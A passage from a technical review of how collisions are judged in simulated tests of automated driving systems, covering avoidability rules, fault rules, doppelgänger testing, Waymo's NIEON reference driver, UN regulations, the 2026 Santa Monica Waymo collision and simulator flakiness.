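- AT(v, x) is the time it needs to cover distance x while accelerating from speed v.
- AV(v, x) is the speed it has reached by then.

Waiting is safe if B(v) ≤ xₑ, where xₑ is the distance to the junction. At a yield sign, going is safe if

L × AT(v, xₑ + c) ≤ xₐ and B(AV(v, xₑ + c)) ≤ x_f,

where L is the speed limit on the main road, c is the length of the junction, xₐ is the approaching car's distance from it, and x_f is the free road beyond it. The ego vehicle must be out of the junction before the other car arrives, and must then be able to stop behind whatever is ahead.

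Suppose Apollo is stopped at the yield sign of a 24-metre junction. Given its acceleration limits, it needs about 5.4 seconds to cross. A car at the 80 km/h speed limit covers 120 metres in that time. Apollo leaves the junction at about 33 km/h and needs another 15.4 metres to stop. It can therefore go if the approaching car is at least 120 metres away and at least 15.4 metres of road are free on the far side. Otherwise it should wait. Every test starts with the ego vehicle far enough away to stop, so it always has at least one safe option.

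The researchers concentrated their tests around the distances at which it becomes safe to go. In one set, Apollo had to merge from a standstill with plenty of free road ahead. It waited when the approaching car started 85 metres away and merged safely when the car started 95 metres away. At 90 metres, Apollo drove into the car's side. Random testing could easily miss such a narrow range of distances.

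They tested Apollo, Autoware, and the drivers built into the CARLA and LGSVL simulators.

| Manoeuvre | Tests | Defects | Collisions among the defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 4,687 | 781 (17%) | 781 |
| Changing lanes | 5,967 | 1,282 (21%) | 403 |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 3,622 | 1,819 (50%) | 221 |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 230 | 80 (35%) | 0 |
| Total | 14,506 | 3,962 (27%) | 1,405 |

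The other defects were software failures, cars that stopped halfway through a lane change, and violations of safety rules, such as the rule against being in the junction when the side road has a green light. Apollo broke this rule in all nine tests in which it was standing at the line when its light turned yellow. The yellow and all-red phases together last 5 seconds, but Apollo needs 5.4 seconds to cross, so it should have waited.

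The researchers added tests wherever the car's decision changed, so the percentages are not failure rates for ordinary driving. They also don't measure vision, because the test software gave Apollo and Autoware the simulator's record of the traffic instead of making them detect the other cars.

Whether the car has a safe option also depends on the driving software's settings. From 54 km/h, CARLA's driver can stop in 15.8 metres, but Apollo needs 31.7. A test with an obstacle 20 metres ahead is therefore fair to CARLA's driver but not to Apollo, even if both control the same car. Developers who programmed gentler braking would get easier tests. Li and colleagues acknowledge the opposite problem, that some of the systems assume unrealistically strong braking or acceleration.

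Whether a collision was avoidable also depends on the car's recent behaviour. Apollo needs 20.4 metres to stop from 54 km/h if it has been braking from 72 km/h, but 31.7 metres if the test starts at 54 km/h, because its braking builds up gradually. At 54 km/h, it could therefore avoid an obstacle 25 metres ahead only if it was already braking.

### Tests that are too hard or too easy

In the 2025 critique, Li and colleagues argue that most methods for generating dangerous scenarios are invalid because they don't check whether the car has a safe response. They call the result *false rejection*, when a system fails a test it could not have passed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) makes the same objection to the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving systems, because its scores don't separate avoidable from unavoidable failures.

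The critique gives equal weight to *false acceptance*, in which a system passes by luck. Suppose the ego vehicle and another car approach a merge at the same constant speed, and they collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same time. If their distances from the merge differ by more than 10 metres, they miss each other even if the ego vehicle ignores the other car. If both distances are drawn at random between 0 and 100 metres, an ego vehicle that ignored all traffic would pass about 81% of the tests.

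Li and colleagues therefore want tests that the ego vehicle can pass only by changing its speed. They also recommend situations in which it has to give way. These can be difficult even when the other cars follow the traffic rules, so the generator does not need to make them drive recklessly.

The results cover the original four systems and four neural networks that drive from sensor data (InterFuser, TransFuser, MILE and LMDrive). At yield signs, InterFuser failed 65.5% of the tests and TransFuser 71.5%, usually around the point where it becomes safe to go. The reported failure rate for Autoware, 61.2%, seems to be a mistake. The 2024 counts give 329 failures in 849 tests, or 38.8%, so 61.2% is the share that Autoware passed.

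Autoware's lane-change results show why the critique also counts excessive caution as a failure. In the 2024 study, Autoware had no defects in 381 lane-change tests because it never changed lanes. The 2025 paper counts this as a failure at every starting speed.

Generating only the hardest fair tests saves simulations if a system that passes them also passes the easier ones. Five of the eight systems, including all four neural networks, failed some easier tests after passing harder ones. MILE did so in 7.3% of its traffic-light tests. A test set of only hard, fair cases can therefore miss serious failures in easier ones.

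### Measuring avoidability after a crash

A tester can also leave the generator unrestricted and sort the collisions afterwards. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) describes a generator that uses two language models to control two cars around the ego vehicle, on the same nine-cell grid as PAFOT. A small "Student" model writes the scenarios. When the search stops making progress, a stronger "Teacher" model provides instructions on what to change.

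Their rule examines the last two seconds before impact. It labels a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment in that time, the ego vehicle had either

- at least 5 metres of free space to one side, or
- a clear distance ahead longer than v²/(2a) + 1.5 metres, where v is its speed and a is 6.5 m/s².

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the required distance is 13.9²/13 + 1.5, or about 16.3 metres. This figure includes no reaction time. A one-second delay would add 13.9 metres, for a total of 30.2 metres.

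The researchers ran three generators against CARLA's built-in driver, first at 60 mph and then at about 48 mph. They also ran Teach-to-Crash against TransFuser, but only in the faster set-up.

| Generator and driver | Share labelled avoidable, faster set-up | Share labelled avoidable, slower set-up |
|---|---|---|
| ChatScene, CARLA's driver | 23.6% | 78.7% |
| PAFOT, CARLA's driver | 30.9% | 30.8% |
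| Teach-to-Crash, CARLA's driver | 39.8% | 80.3% |
| Teach-to-Crash, TransFuser | 84.1% | Not tested |

In the faster set-up, the rule labelled most of the collisions from all three generators unavoidable for CARLA's driver. Teach-to-Crash had the highest share of avoidable collisions, but its prompts instructed the Student to favour these, and the Student received the label of each recent collision. The share also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 60% is the average of the two set-ups.

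The two-second window makes the label depend oddly on speed. If the ego vehicle drives at a steady 60 mph into a car that has been standing in its lane, in full view, for the last kilometre, it is 54 metres away two seconds before impact. The rule requires 57 metres, so it labels the collision unavoidable unless there is free space to the side. At 48 mph, the ego vehicle is 43 metres away and needs only 37, so the rule labels the same mistake avoidable. This may partly explain why two of the generators did so much better in the slower set-up, though it does not explain why PAFOT's share stayed the same.

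The rule also makes errors in other situations:

- When the ego vehicle follows a moving car, the rule requires enough room for a complete stop, although slowing down slightly might prevent the crash.
- Free space to the side counts even a tenth of a second before impact, when there is no time to steer into it.
- If another car rams the ego vehicle from behind on an open road, the road ahead is clear and the rule labels the crash avoidable. Braking would only have made it happen sooner. The software can leave out rear collisions, but one of the paper's three example crashes is at the right rear.

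Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and describe the label as weak evidence that a crash exposes a flaw the developers could fix. They recommend that future researchers calculate which positions the car could have reached.

*Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024), unlike the work above, uses a rule based on what the car detected. It treats a collision as avoidable if both the camera and the lidar detected the other road user in at least 90% of the 60 frames before impact, which is 2.7 of the last 3 seconds. The researchers consider this enough time to react at 3 metres per second, but a car at 50 km/h might have much less time to spare.

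Whether this rule suits a test of vision depends on what "detected" means. If it means that the other road user was in the sensor's view, the rule sensibly discards collisions with pedestrians who were hidden behind a van. If it means that the driving software recognised them, the rule also discards the failures that a vision test should find. For example, if a pedestrian was in the camera's view for three seconds and the software never recognised them, the rule would class the collision as unavoidable.

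### Deciding fault from the point of impact

Many benchmarks decide who was at fault from where the vehicles touched and which of them was moving. nuPlan, a widely used benchmark for planners, divides collisions into five types:

| Type of collision | Ego vehicle at fault? | A case in which this seems wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The ego vehicle had stopped | No | It had stopped on a motorway for no reason |
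| The other road user had stopped | Yes | A car cut in 5 metres ahead and braked to a halt |
| The ego vehicle's front hit a moving road user | Yes | The other car had just run a red light |
| A moving road user hit the ego vehicle from behind | No | The ego vehicle had braked hard for nothing |
| Side impact | Only if the ego vehicle was across two lanes or off the road | It had stayed in its lane while running a red light |

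These rules are quick to apply and need no judgement about intentions. They are especially useful when the other cars repeat recorded movements and so cannot brake for the ego vehicle. Counting the resulting rear-end collisions as failures would penalise the ego vehicle for reasonable braking.

But the same rules miss one of the most important failures of a camera-guided car, which is braking for an obstacle that isn't there. Suppose the system mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes hard from 50 km/h when the road ahead is clear. The driver behind is following at 15 metres and takes 1.5 seconds to react. In that time their car travels 21 metres, so it hits the ego vehicle. nuPlan's rules do not hold the ego vehicle at fault, whether it is still rolling or has just stopped. A court might well agree, since the other driver was following too closely, but the developers would still want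 to know that their software brakes for shadows.

AutoFuzz's filter would also miss this crash, because it excludes collisions outside the front camera's view. Needless stops do happen in tests. *Drivora* (2026) reports that a driving system built on a vision-language model misread a speed-limit sign as a stop sign and then stayed stopped for a long time.

Teach-to-Crash's rule would label the shadow crash avoidable because the road ahead was clear. The label is correct but the reasoning is wrong, because the rule checks whether the car had room to stop, and stopping was the mistake. A better check would be to rerun the scenario without the other road users. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* does this ten times to establish the car's normal path, so that evasive manoeuvres stand out. If the car brakes in the same place on an empty road, the other traffic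 didn't cause it to brake.

Li and colleagues used an even simpler rule in 2024, under which the vehicle whose front hit the other is at fault. In their tables, the approaching car hit the ego vehicle in 948 of the 1,405 collisions, so the rule puts the approaching car at fault in two thirds of them, even though the ego vehicle had to give way. In some cases the ego vehicle may have pulled out with plenty of room and the other car failed to slow down, but if it pulled out too late, the rule puts the wrong vehicle at fault. The researchers counted collisions as defects whichever vehicle the rule put at fault, so any such errors did not affect their totals.

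Fault can also make less difference to a score than it seems to. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, present another benchmark for planners. Their score for a scenario is

(1 − at-fault collision) × (1 − off-road) × (goal reached) × (driving quality),

where the first three terms use 1 for yes and 0 for no. An at-fault collision therefore reduces the score to zero. But a run ends as soon as the ego vehicle collides with anyone, so after a collision that was not its fault it never reaches its goal. By this formula, it scores zero either way.

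### Putting the same driver in every car

*Doppelgänger testing* runs a copy of the system under test in every car, so developers don't have to decide which car was to blame for a collision. Yuqi Huai and colleagues introduced it in 2023 with a tool called DoppelTest. According to Li and colleagues, all its cars start from a standstill, so no copy begins in a position where a collision is unavoidable. If two cars collide, at least one copy of the software must have driven badly, and the developers have a fault to fix.

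The approach can also reveal problems that arise only between automated cars. *Drivora*, which can run one system in several cars at once, produced a deadlock between them.

However, it doesn't prevent duplicates. Li and colleagues report that 52 of 330 DoppelTest scenarios ended in a collision, but only four of the collisions were distinct. The others differed from those four only in objects that should not have affected the car's decisions.

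A more serious limitation is that all the traffic drives in the same style, so a cautious copy of the autopilot can rescue another copy from a risky situation. This happened in one set of the 2024 tests by Li and colleagues, where an autopilot also drove the approaching car. Apollo reached a merge at 54 km/h and, by the formula, needed the approaching car to be at least 103 metres away. It merged safely at 65 to 80 metres because the other car stopped to let it in, which a human driver on a main road might not have done.

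The benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues provides some evidence of how much the behavior of other cars can affect a planner's score. One of their planners learned to drive entirely among copies of itself. In 1,000 difficult scenarios, it scored 59.5 out of 100 among cars driven by the same kind of network, 46.7 among cars that followed a simple rule-based model, and 38.8 among cars that repeated recorded human driving. The last score is lower partly because recorded cars cannot react. All the planners did better among the network's cars than among the rule-based ones, but the difference was 13 points for this planner and only 5 or 6 for the three that did not use the network. Most driving systems have not trained among their own copies, so the effect on them may be smaller.

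Copies of a driving system also cannot simulate pedestrians or cyclists, and they will not drive like a drunk or impatient human unless the system itself does. Doppelgänger testing is good at producing collisions that must be the software's fault, but it cannot test how the software copes with other people's mistakes.

### Crashes that somebody else caused

Li and colleagues deliberately exclude such mistakes. They argue that if a car runs a stop sign and hits an ego vehicle that had priority, this should not count as a failure of the ego vehicle's software. A system is designed for certain conditions, they reason, including that other drivers obey the rules. A generator that is allowed to break the rules can create situations that nobody could handle.

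Good drivers also avoid crashes that would have been someone else's fault. They slow down when a child is playing near the kerb, and they brake for a car that is clearly not going to stop. Developers test for this ability. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes tests in which another road user creates the conflict and the Waymo car has to take urgent evasive action. Waymo draws the scenarios partly from police crash records and from video of human crashes and near-crashes.

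The reply seems right about avoidable collisions. Li and colleagues combine two conditions, that the ego vehicle could have responded safely and that the other drivers obeyed the rules. Only the first is needed to make a test fair. If a car runs a stop sign 60 metres ahead in full view and the ego vehicle continues at 50 km/h without braking and hits it, the ego vehicle's software has a serious weakness, whoever was legally at fault. A filter based on avoidability would keep that collision, which a filter based on blame would discard.

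Recording blame is still useful because it helps developers work out what kind of defect to look for. A car that pulls out in front of others probably misjudges gaps or misses approaching traffic. One that fails to brake for a rule-breaker may be predicting that everyone else will obey the rules. *DynNPC* (2024) searches mainly for violations caused by the system under test, which makes sense for finding the first kind of defect but would tend to miss the second.

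It is harder to decide how quickly the car should have reacted. Suppose the rule-breaker appears 25 metres ahead instead of 60, and the ego vehicle is again doing 50 km/h. The formula in Teach-to-Crash gives a stopping distance of 16.3 metres with no reaction delay, 23.3 metres with a half-second delay, and 30.2 metres with a one-second delay. The car can therefore avoid the collision if it reacts in half a second but not if it takes a full second, so the tester has to decide what reaction time to expect before judging whether the collision was avoidable.

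## Comparison with a competent human driver

A rule for avoidable collisions has to include an assumed reaction time, which testers can base on what a good human driver could manage. A *reference driver* is a computer model of such a person. The tester runs it through the same scenarios as the system under test, and the system fails if it does worse than the model. If neither can avoid a crash, the crash doesn't count against the system, so the tester doesn't need a separate filter for impossible tests.

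Regulators often describe the human driver used for comparison as "competent and careful". A competent driver handles an emergency well once it has begun, while a careful driver makes emergencies rarer and milder, for instance by slowing down before passing a school. Most scenario tests measure competence. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) criticises virtual testing for concentrating on collision avoidance and lacking a way to assess driving behaviour as a whole.

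### Waymo's attentive driver

In 2022 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published the most detailed account of such a test. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* covers only conflicts that another road user starts, such as a driver running a red light or somebody jumping from the back of a double-parked lorry into the car's path. Waymo tests sensor failures separately.

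1. Engineers list the conflicts that could occur in the area where the cars will drive, and vary speeds, positions and obstructions to the view.
2. They turn each one into a simulation, mostly from sensor data recorded on a test track. If a conflict is too dangerous to stage, they simulate the sensor data as well.
3. Waymo's software drives through the simulation, including its perception software.
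4. The reference driver faces the same conflict.
5. A program compares the number of collisions and serious injuries across groups of similar scenarios.

The reference driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), is never drunk or tired and is always looking at the danger when it appears. Waymo's engineers acknowledge that no real driver performs at this level all the time, because everybody looks away from the road now and then.

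NIEON's response time depends on how abruptly the conflict develops. The engineers measure the *ramp-up time*, from the start of the surprising event to its end, and fit a straight line to data from human drivers who had their eyes on the road:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time.

Suppose the intercept is 0.4 seconds and the slope is 0.8 (both numbers are invented). If a child dashes out and the ramp-up time is 0.3 seconds, the driver responds after 0.64 seconds. If a car drifts out of its lane over 1.5 seconds, the driver responds after 1.6 seconds. At 50 km/h, the driver's own car travels about 9 metres before the driver responds to the child, and about 22 metres before the driver responds to the drifting car.

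Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering the intercept, which has much the same effect as comparing the software with quicker drivers. It uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, because pedestrians and cyclists are more likely to be badly hurt.

Once NIEON responds, the simulation runs three manoeuvres (braking alone, swerving left and swerving right) and keeps the one with the best outcome. A real driver would have to pick one immediately and might pick badly. This makes NIEON harder to beat than an attentive human with the same reaction time.

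There is some evidence that NIEON is a demanding standard. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond with NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo also did those reconstructions, and it chooses the intercepts, so an outside regulator might want to set the intercepts itself.

### Scoring by group

The first measure is the number of collisions. It leaves out impacts purely to the rear of the car and impacts while the car is stationary. The second is the number of serious injury events. For each collision, a model estimates the probability that somebody suffers a serious injury, and the collision counts as an event if that probability reaches a threshold:

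| Who is involved | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Two vehicles | 5% |
| Child on foot | 1.5% |
| Other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | 10% |

Waymo sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict and type of road user, and also into two broad groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. To pass, the software must do at least as well as NIEON on both measures in every group.

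This differs from the oracles in earlier sections, which judge one run at a time. Here is an invented group of 200 scenarios:

| | NIEON avoids the collision | NIEON collides |
|---|---|---|
| Software avoids the collision | 150 | 25 |
| Software collides | 15 | 10 |

The software has 25 collisions and NIEON, the model of an attentive driver, has 35, so the software passes on total collisions. But in 15 scenarios, the software hits something that NIEON avoids. An oracle that compared the two drivers scenario by scenario would report 15 failures.

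Waymo's engineers argue that it isn't practical to beat the NIEON model in every variation, partly because the model always gets the best of its three manoeuvres. That is reasonable if the 15 collisions are scattered. If most of them involve people in dark clothing, they suggest a weakness in the software's vision that can't be seen in the group total. Small groups reduce this risk but don't remove it, so it would make sense for developers to investigate these collisions even when the group passes.

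The totals also depend on which scenarios the engineers include. If a group contained only very easy conflicts, any competent software would tie with NIEON. To guard against this, the engineers run NIEON with several response times and check whether its failure rate changes significantly. If it doesn't, the group doesn't distinguish quick drivers from slow ones, so they add scenarios. They do this without looking at the software's results.

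### What Waymo reported

Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios. About 48% involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The software met the criteria for both collisions and serious injuries.

The paper gives no figures for individual groups, so readers can't tell by how much the software beat NIEON. A narrow win might not mean much, because a group's collision score could change by around 1.5% of its scenarios when Waymo repeated the evaluation about ten times with the same software.

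Waymo also checked whether the scenarios covered what happened on the road. It reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over and someone else had caused the conflict. A quarter of them (106) had no equivalent in the test set, and nearly half of those involved vehicles pulling out of driveways or parking spaces in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added scenarios to fill the gaps, but the number of missing cases suggests that other gaps remained.

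Waymo's cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras, so the results are not evidence about driving by camera alone. But the criterion is based on collisions and injuries, and a tester could apply it unchanged to a car that has only cameras. Because Waymo's software has to detect other road users from sensor data, the test can also catch failures of perception, unlike the many studies that give the planner a perfect list of objects. Waymo also repeated the whole set in simulated light fog.

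### The cut-in formula in UN Regulation 157

Regulators have written simpler reference drivers into law. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which at first could operate only on motorways at up to 60 km/h. Its paragraph 5.2.5.2 deals with a slower car that cuts in ahead. The system must avoid a collision if, as the other car enters the lane,

TTC > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35,

where TTC is in seconds and v, the closing speed, is in metres per second. The first term is the time to collision at which steady braking at 6 m/s² would just prevent contact. The second allows 0.35 seconds before the braking takes effect.

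At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the threshold is 10/12 + 0.35, or 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. The car uses 3.5 metres during the 0.35-second delay and 8.3 metres while braking. The system has failed if it hits a car that cuts in 15 metres ahead, but a collision does not breach this requirement if the gap is only 10 metres.

The system has about 1.07 seconds from the other car's first visible sideways movement, because the rule's 0.35-second delay applies only if that movement has already been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. This is closer to what an alert person might need than 0.35 seconds alone, which looks too short for a human.

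The threshold rises with closing speed, reaching about 2 seconds at 20 m/s, so it avoids the problem with SimFusion's fixed limit of 0.5 seconds.

The formula determines which collisions the system has to prevent. It doesn't measure how dangerously the car is driving, but *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) uses it that way, classing the car as unsafe whenever the actual time to collision is below the threshold. Under that rule, the car becomes unsafe when another driver cuts in 10 metres ahead, however well the car responds.

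### How much the choice of reference driver matters

*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) ran several driver models through the same simulated traffic, including one based on Regulation 157 and one based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for keeping a safe distance. These are the results for 3,620 cut-ins:

| | Regulation 157 model | RSS model |
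|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 349 (10%) | 266 (7%) |
| Time to collision fell below 1 second | 2,249 (62%) | 157 (4%) |

There must be at least 83 cut-ins in which the Regulation 157 model crashed and the RSS model did not. A system under test that also crashed in those cut-ins would match one reference driver and do worse than the other.

The second row shows a larger difference. The Regulation 157 model starts to brake only when the time to collision drops below its threshold, so it had a near miss in most of the cut-ins and would fail a near-miss oracle in those cases. Few people would call such a driver careful. The RSS model rarely came that close. It had more collisions than near misses, partly because some cars cut in so late that they hit the ego vehicle from the side without ever being in front of it, so no time to collision could be calculated.

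To establish which model drives most like a competent person, researchers have to compare each one with what people did in similar conflicts, not only with the other models. Waymo made this kind of comparison when it fitted NIEON's response times. Researchers also have to decide which people count as competent.

### European rules for fully automated vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers automated parking and vehicles that drive themselves in a defined area or on a fixed route. It also uses time to collision, but extends the definition to crossing traffic. If a pedestrian is about to cross the road, the time to collision is the car's distance from the pedestrian's line of movement divided by the car's speed. A car moving at 10 m/s, 12 metres from that line, has a time to collision of 1.2 seconds and would need to brake at about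 4.2 m/s² to stop before reaching it.

Unlike the usual definition, this one gives a finite number even if the car and pedestrian would never collide, so a tester can use it to set a requirement at a junction. But it does not distinguish a pedestrian who will be safely across before the car arrives from one who will be right in front of it.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to show that their system poses no "unreasonable risk", defined as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. This comparison with humans differs from Waymo's in two ways. It concerns overall risk, so a single crash can't determine whether a system passes. The definition also doesn't specify that the human driver is sober or watching the road. If the comparison is with ordinary traffic, the test is easier to pass because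 some of those drivers are drunk or distracted.

Scenario tests can contribute to a comparison with a competent human driver but can't complete it, because they don't measure how often each scenario occurs on the road. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the European framework never resolves this uncertainty before approval. The framework leaves much of that task to monitoring after the vehicles are in use, which in effect makes the public part of the experiment.

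### The new UN rules and their legal status

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for two sets of rules on automated driving, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Both take a competent and careful human driver as the standard. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* omits "careful" from its summary of the requirement, which says performance must "match or exceed that of a competent human driver".

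According to the meeting records in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules depend less on strict pass/fail tests than on how the manufacturer manages safety, its *safety case* (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and its monitoring of vehicles on the road. They contain no single deciding formula like the one for cut-ins. A manufacturer could presumably use a model such as NIEON in its safety case, and the approval authority would have to judge whether the modelled driver is competent and careful enough. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) is meant to help with such judgments by providing explanations and examples alongside the legal text.

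Regulation 185 is not yet in force, and its number is still provisional. Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, the countries that are party to the underlying agreement have six months to object. If no more than one fifth of them object by the end of January 2027, the regulation is adopted and takes effect the same day. UN News reported a shorter wait of roughly a month.

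Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a separate agreement, under which countries have to write it into their own law. In January 2026 the American delegate said the United States would publish the draft for public comment. China's delegate described a national regulation based on the same draft, with more detailed provisions.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

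The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into the next street, travelling at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and ran across the road through the gap behind a large SUV. The car braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

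Waymo reports in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to its model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo presents the difference as evidence of a safety benefit. If the figures are right, the benefit is considerable, since a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph.

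The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, instead opened an investigation into whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children around (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). It also noted a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

This collision would count as a failure under some of the definitions in earlier sections but not others. As far as anyone has reported, the car stayed in its lane, so it would not fail under the out-of-bounds rule. It was also travelling below the posted limit of 25 mph. Under nuPlan's rules it would be at fault, because its front hit a moving road user. In Waymo's own scoring, the car and the modelled human would tie on collisions, since both hit the girl, and the injury measure could only favour the car.

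### What 2 mph would have changed

Waymo's two impact speeds both start from an approach at 17 mph, and simple arithmetic shows how much depends on that. If a car brakes at a steady rate a over a distance d, its speed falls from u to v, where

v² = u² − 2ad.

For Waymo's car, u was 17 mph and v was about 6 mph, so braking reduced the square of its speed by 17² − 6² = 253. If the car had approached at 15 mph and braked equally hard from the same place, it would have stopped before reaching the girl, because 15² is only 225. The highest approach speed from which it could have stopped is √253, or 15.9 mph.

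The figure of 15 mph comes from the speed limit in the school zone that had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of impact.

The same calculation applies to the modelled human. With braking at 7 m/s², a driver who hits the girl at 14 mph instead of 6 must have started to brake about 0.3 seconds later. If that driver had approached at 12 mph, they would also have stopped just in time.

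| Driver | Approach speed | Start of braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car | 17 mph | As it happened | Just under 6 mph |
| Modelled attentive human | 17 mph | About 0.3 s later | 14 mph |
| Waymo's car, slower approach | 15 mph | As it happened | Stops in time |
| Attentive human, slower approach | 12 mph | About 0.3 s later | Stops in time |

These figures are rough because the published speeds are rounded and the calculation assumes that the girl appears when the car is the same distance away. But they show that slowing down slightly beforehand could have achieved more than the software's quicker reaction did.

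Comparison with NIEON doesn't measure this difference, because it begins when the conflict does and gives the modelled human the car's speed. Waymo's 2022 paper contains a small example of how the reference model depends on the car's earlier driving. One software release braked earlier for pedestrians than the previous one, and this also changed when the reference model began its evasive manoeuvre. A system that drove past schools much too fast would be compared with an attentive human driving at the same speed. In many of the resulting conflicts neither could stop in time, and their collision counts would be equal.

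Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, made this objection within days of the crash. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he accepts that models like NIEON are useful but argues that they ignore whether the car should have been more cautious before the child became visible. A child stepping out between vehicles at drop-off time is an ordinary event that a careful driver expects. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

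The objection is a convincing criticism of the comparison, but it doesn't show that the car was driving carelessly. It was going 8 mph below the limit at that spot, possibly as a deliberate precaution. Koopman acknowledges that outsiders don't know whether the car had adapted to its surroundings. Even 15 mph would have been too fast if the girl had run out a few metres closer to the car, so it looks like the obvious speed only in hindsight.

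The objection also does not invalidate Waymo's test. The 2022 paper limits the test to urgent responses to other people's surprising actions and describes it as one of several methods that Waymo uses. The objection applies when someone uses the result to judge more broadly whether the car drove well.

As of early December 2026, neither the NTSB nor NHTSA appears to have published a conclusion. The NTSB has given a preliminary account but has not determined a probable cause. NHTSA asked Waymo, among other things, how its cars determine the speed limit in school zones and how they detect children and groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

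### Testing for care before the conflict

To test for care, a tester would have to start the scenario earlier, for instance when the car turns into the street beside the school, and let the reference driver set the speed. Deciding what that speed should be is much harder than measuring a reaction time.

Slowing down always helps, but no speed removes the danger. With a one-second reaction and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 20 metres to stop from 25 mph, 12 metres from 17 mph and 6 metres from 10 mph. A child who runs out 3 metres ahead is in danger at any of these speeds. How much a careful driver slows down therefore depends on the chance that a child will run out, which is much higher at 8:30 on a school day than at midnight.

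A tester could record how fast experienced drivers with good safety records pass the same school at the same hour, and give the reference driver a speed from that range. The tester would still have to choose between the average and the more cautious end. If most of these drivers pass too fast, a reference driver set to their average speed would too.

With a metamorphic relation, the tester doesn't have to choose an exact speed. The tester simulates the same street twice, once empty and once with children on the pavement and a crossing guard at the corner, and checks that the car drives more slowly the second time. Like the relations for rain and snow, this one needs an exception for a car that already drives slowly enough in the first run.

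The same test would work for Koopman's other example, a Zoox robotaxi that hit the opening door of a parked car in January 2026. Zoox called the contact unavoidable. A careful driver who had just seen somebody park might have slowed down or moved over. The tester could therefore compare a run past an empty parked car with a run past one with someone in the driver's seat.

Such tests require more of a camera-based system's vision. An oracle like SimsV, which checks the list of detected obstacles, would pass a system that labelled the crossing guard as a pedestrian. To slow down for the right reason, the system also has to recognise that this pedestrian is a crossing guard and that more children are probably nearby.

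## Failures caused by the simulator

Every oracle described so far depends on a simulator's record of what the car did. That record can change between runs of the same test, leave out a collision, or differ from what would happen in another simulator or on a real road. In those cases, a pass or a fail is weak evidence of whether the driving software has a fault.

### When the same test passes and fails

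Software testers call a test *flaky* if it passes on some runs and fails on others with no change to the test or the software. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran each randomly generated test ten times and counted how many tests changed verdict between runs. They had already fixed the random seeds and made the simulator wait for the driving software at each step.

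| Driver and setting | Tests | Share that changed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| BeamNG.AI on an empty road, as in the contests | 1,000 | 1% |
| Pylot in CARLA | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| CARLA's rule-based driver | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| TransFuser in CARLA | 100 | 0–40% |
| BeamNG.AI in a town with traffic | 1,000 | 22–74% |

The figures are ranges because every set-up except the first had four separate requirements: staying in the lane, avoiding other vehicles, avoiding fixed objects, and reaching the goal. The low figure for the empty road is encouraging for the road contests, but it comes from a driver that uses no camera.

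The researchers conclude that modular systems such as Pylot, which combines several neural networks with a conventional controller, are less flaky than a single network such as TransFuser. This was true for lane-keeping, where Pylot's flakiness rate was 1% and TransFuser's was 40%. For distance to other vehicles, TransFuser's rate was slightly lower, at 4% compared with 6% for Pylot.

The 74% is doubtful because it would mean that 744 tests both passed and failed within ten runs, so at most about 670 of them should have failed in a single run. But in a related experiment that ran the same number of random tests once each, 712 failed. The lane-keeping rate for the same set-up, 67%, doesn't have this problem.

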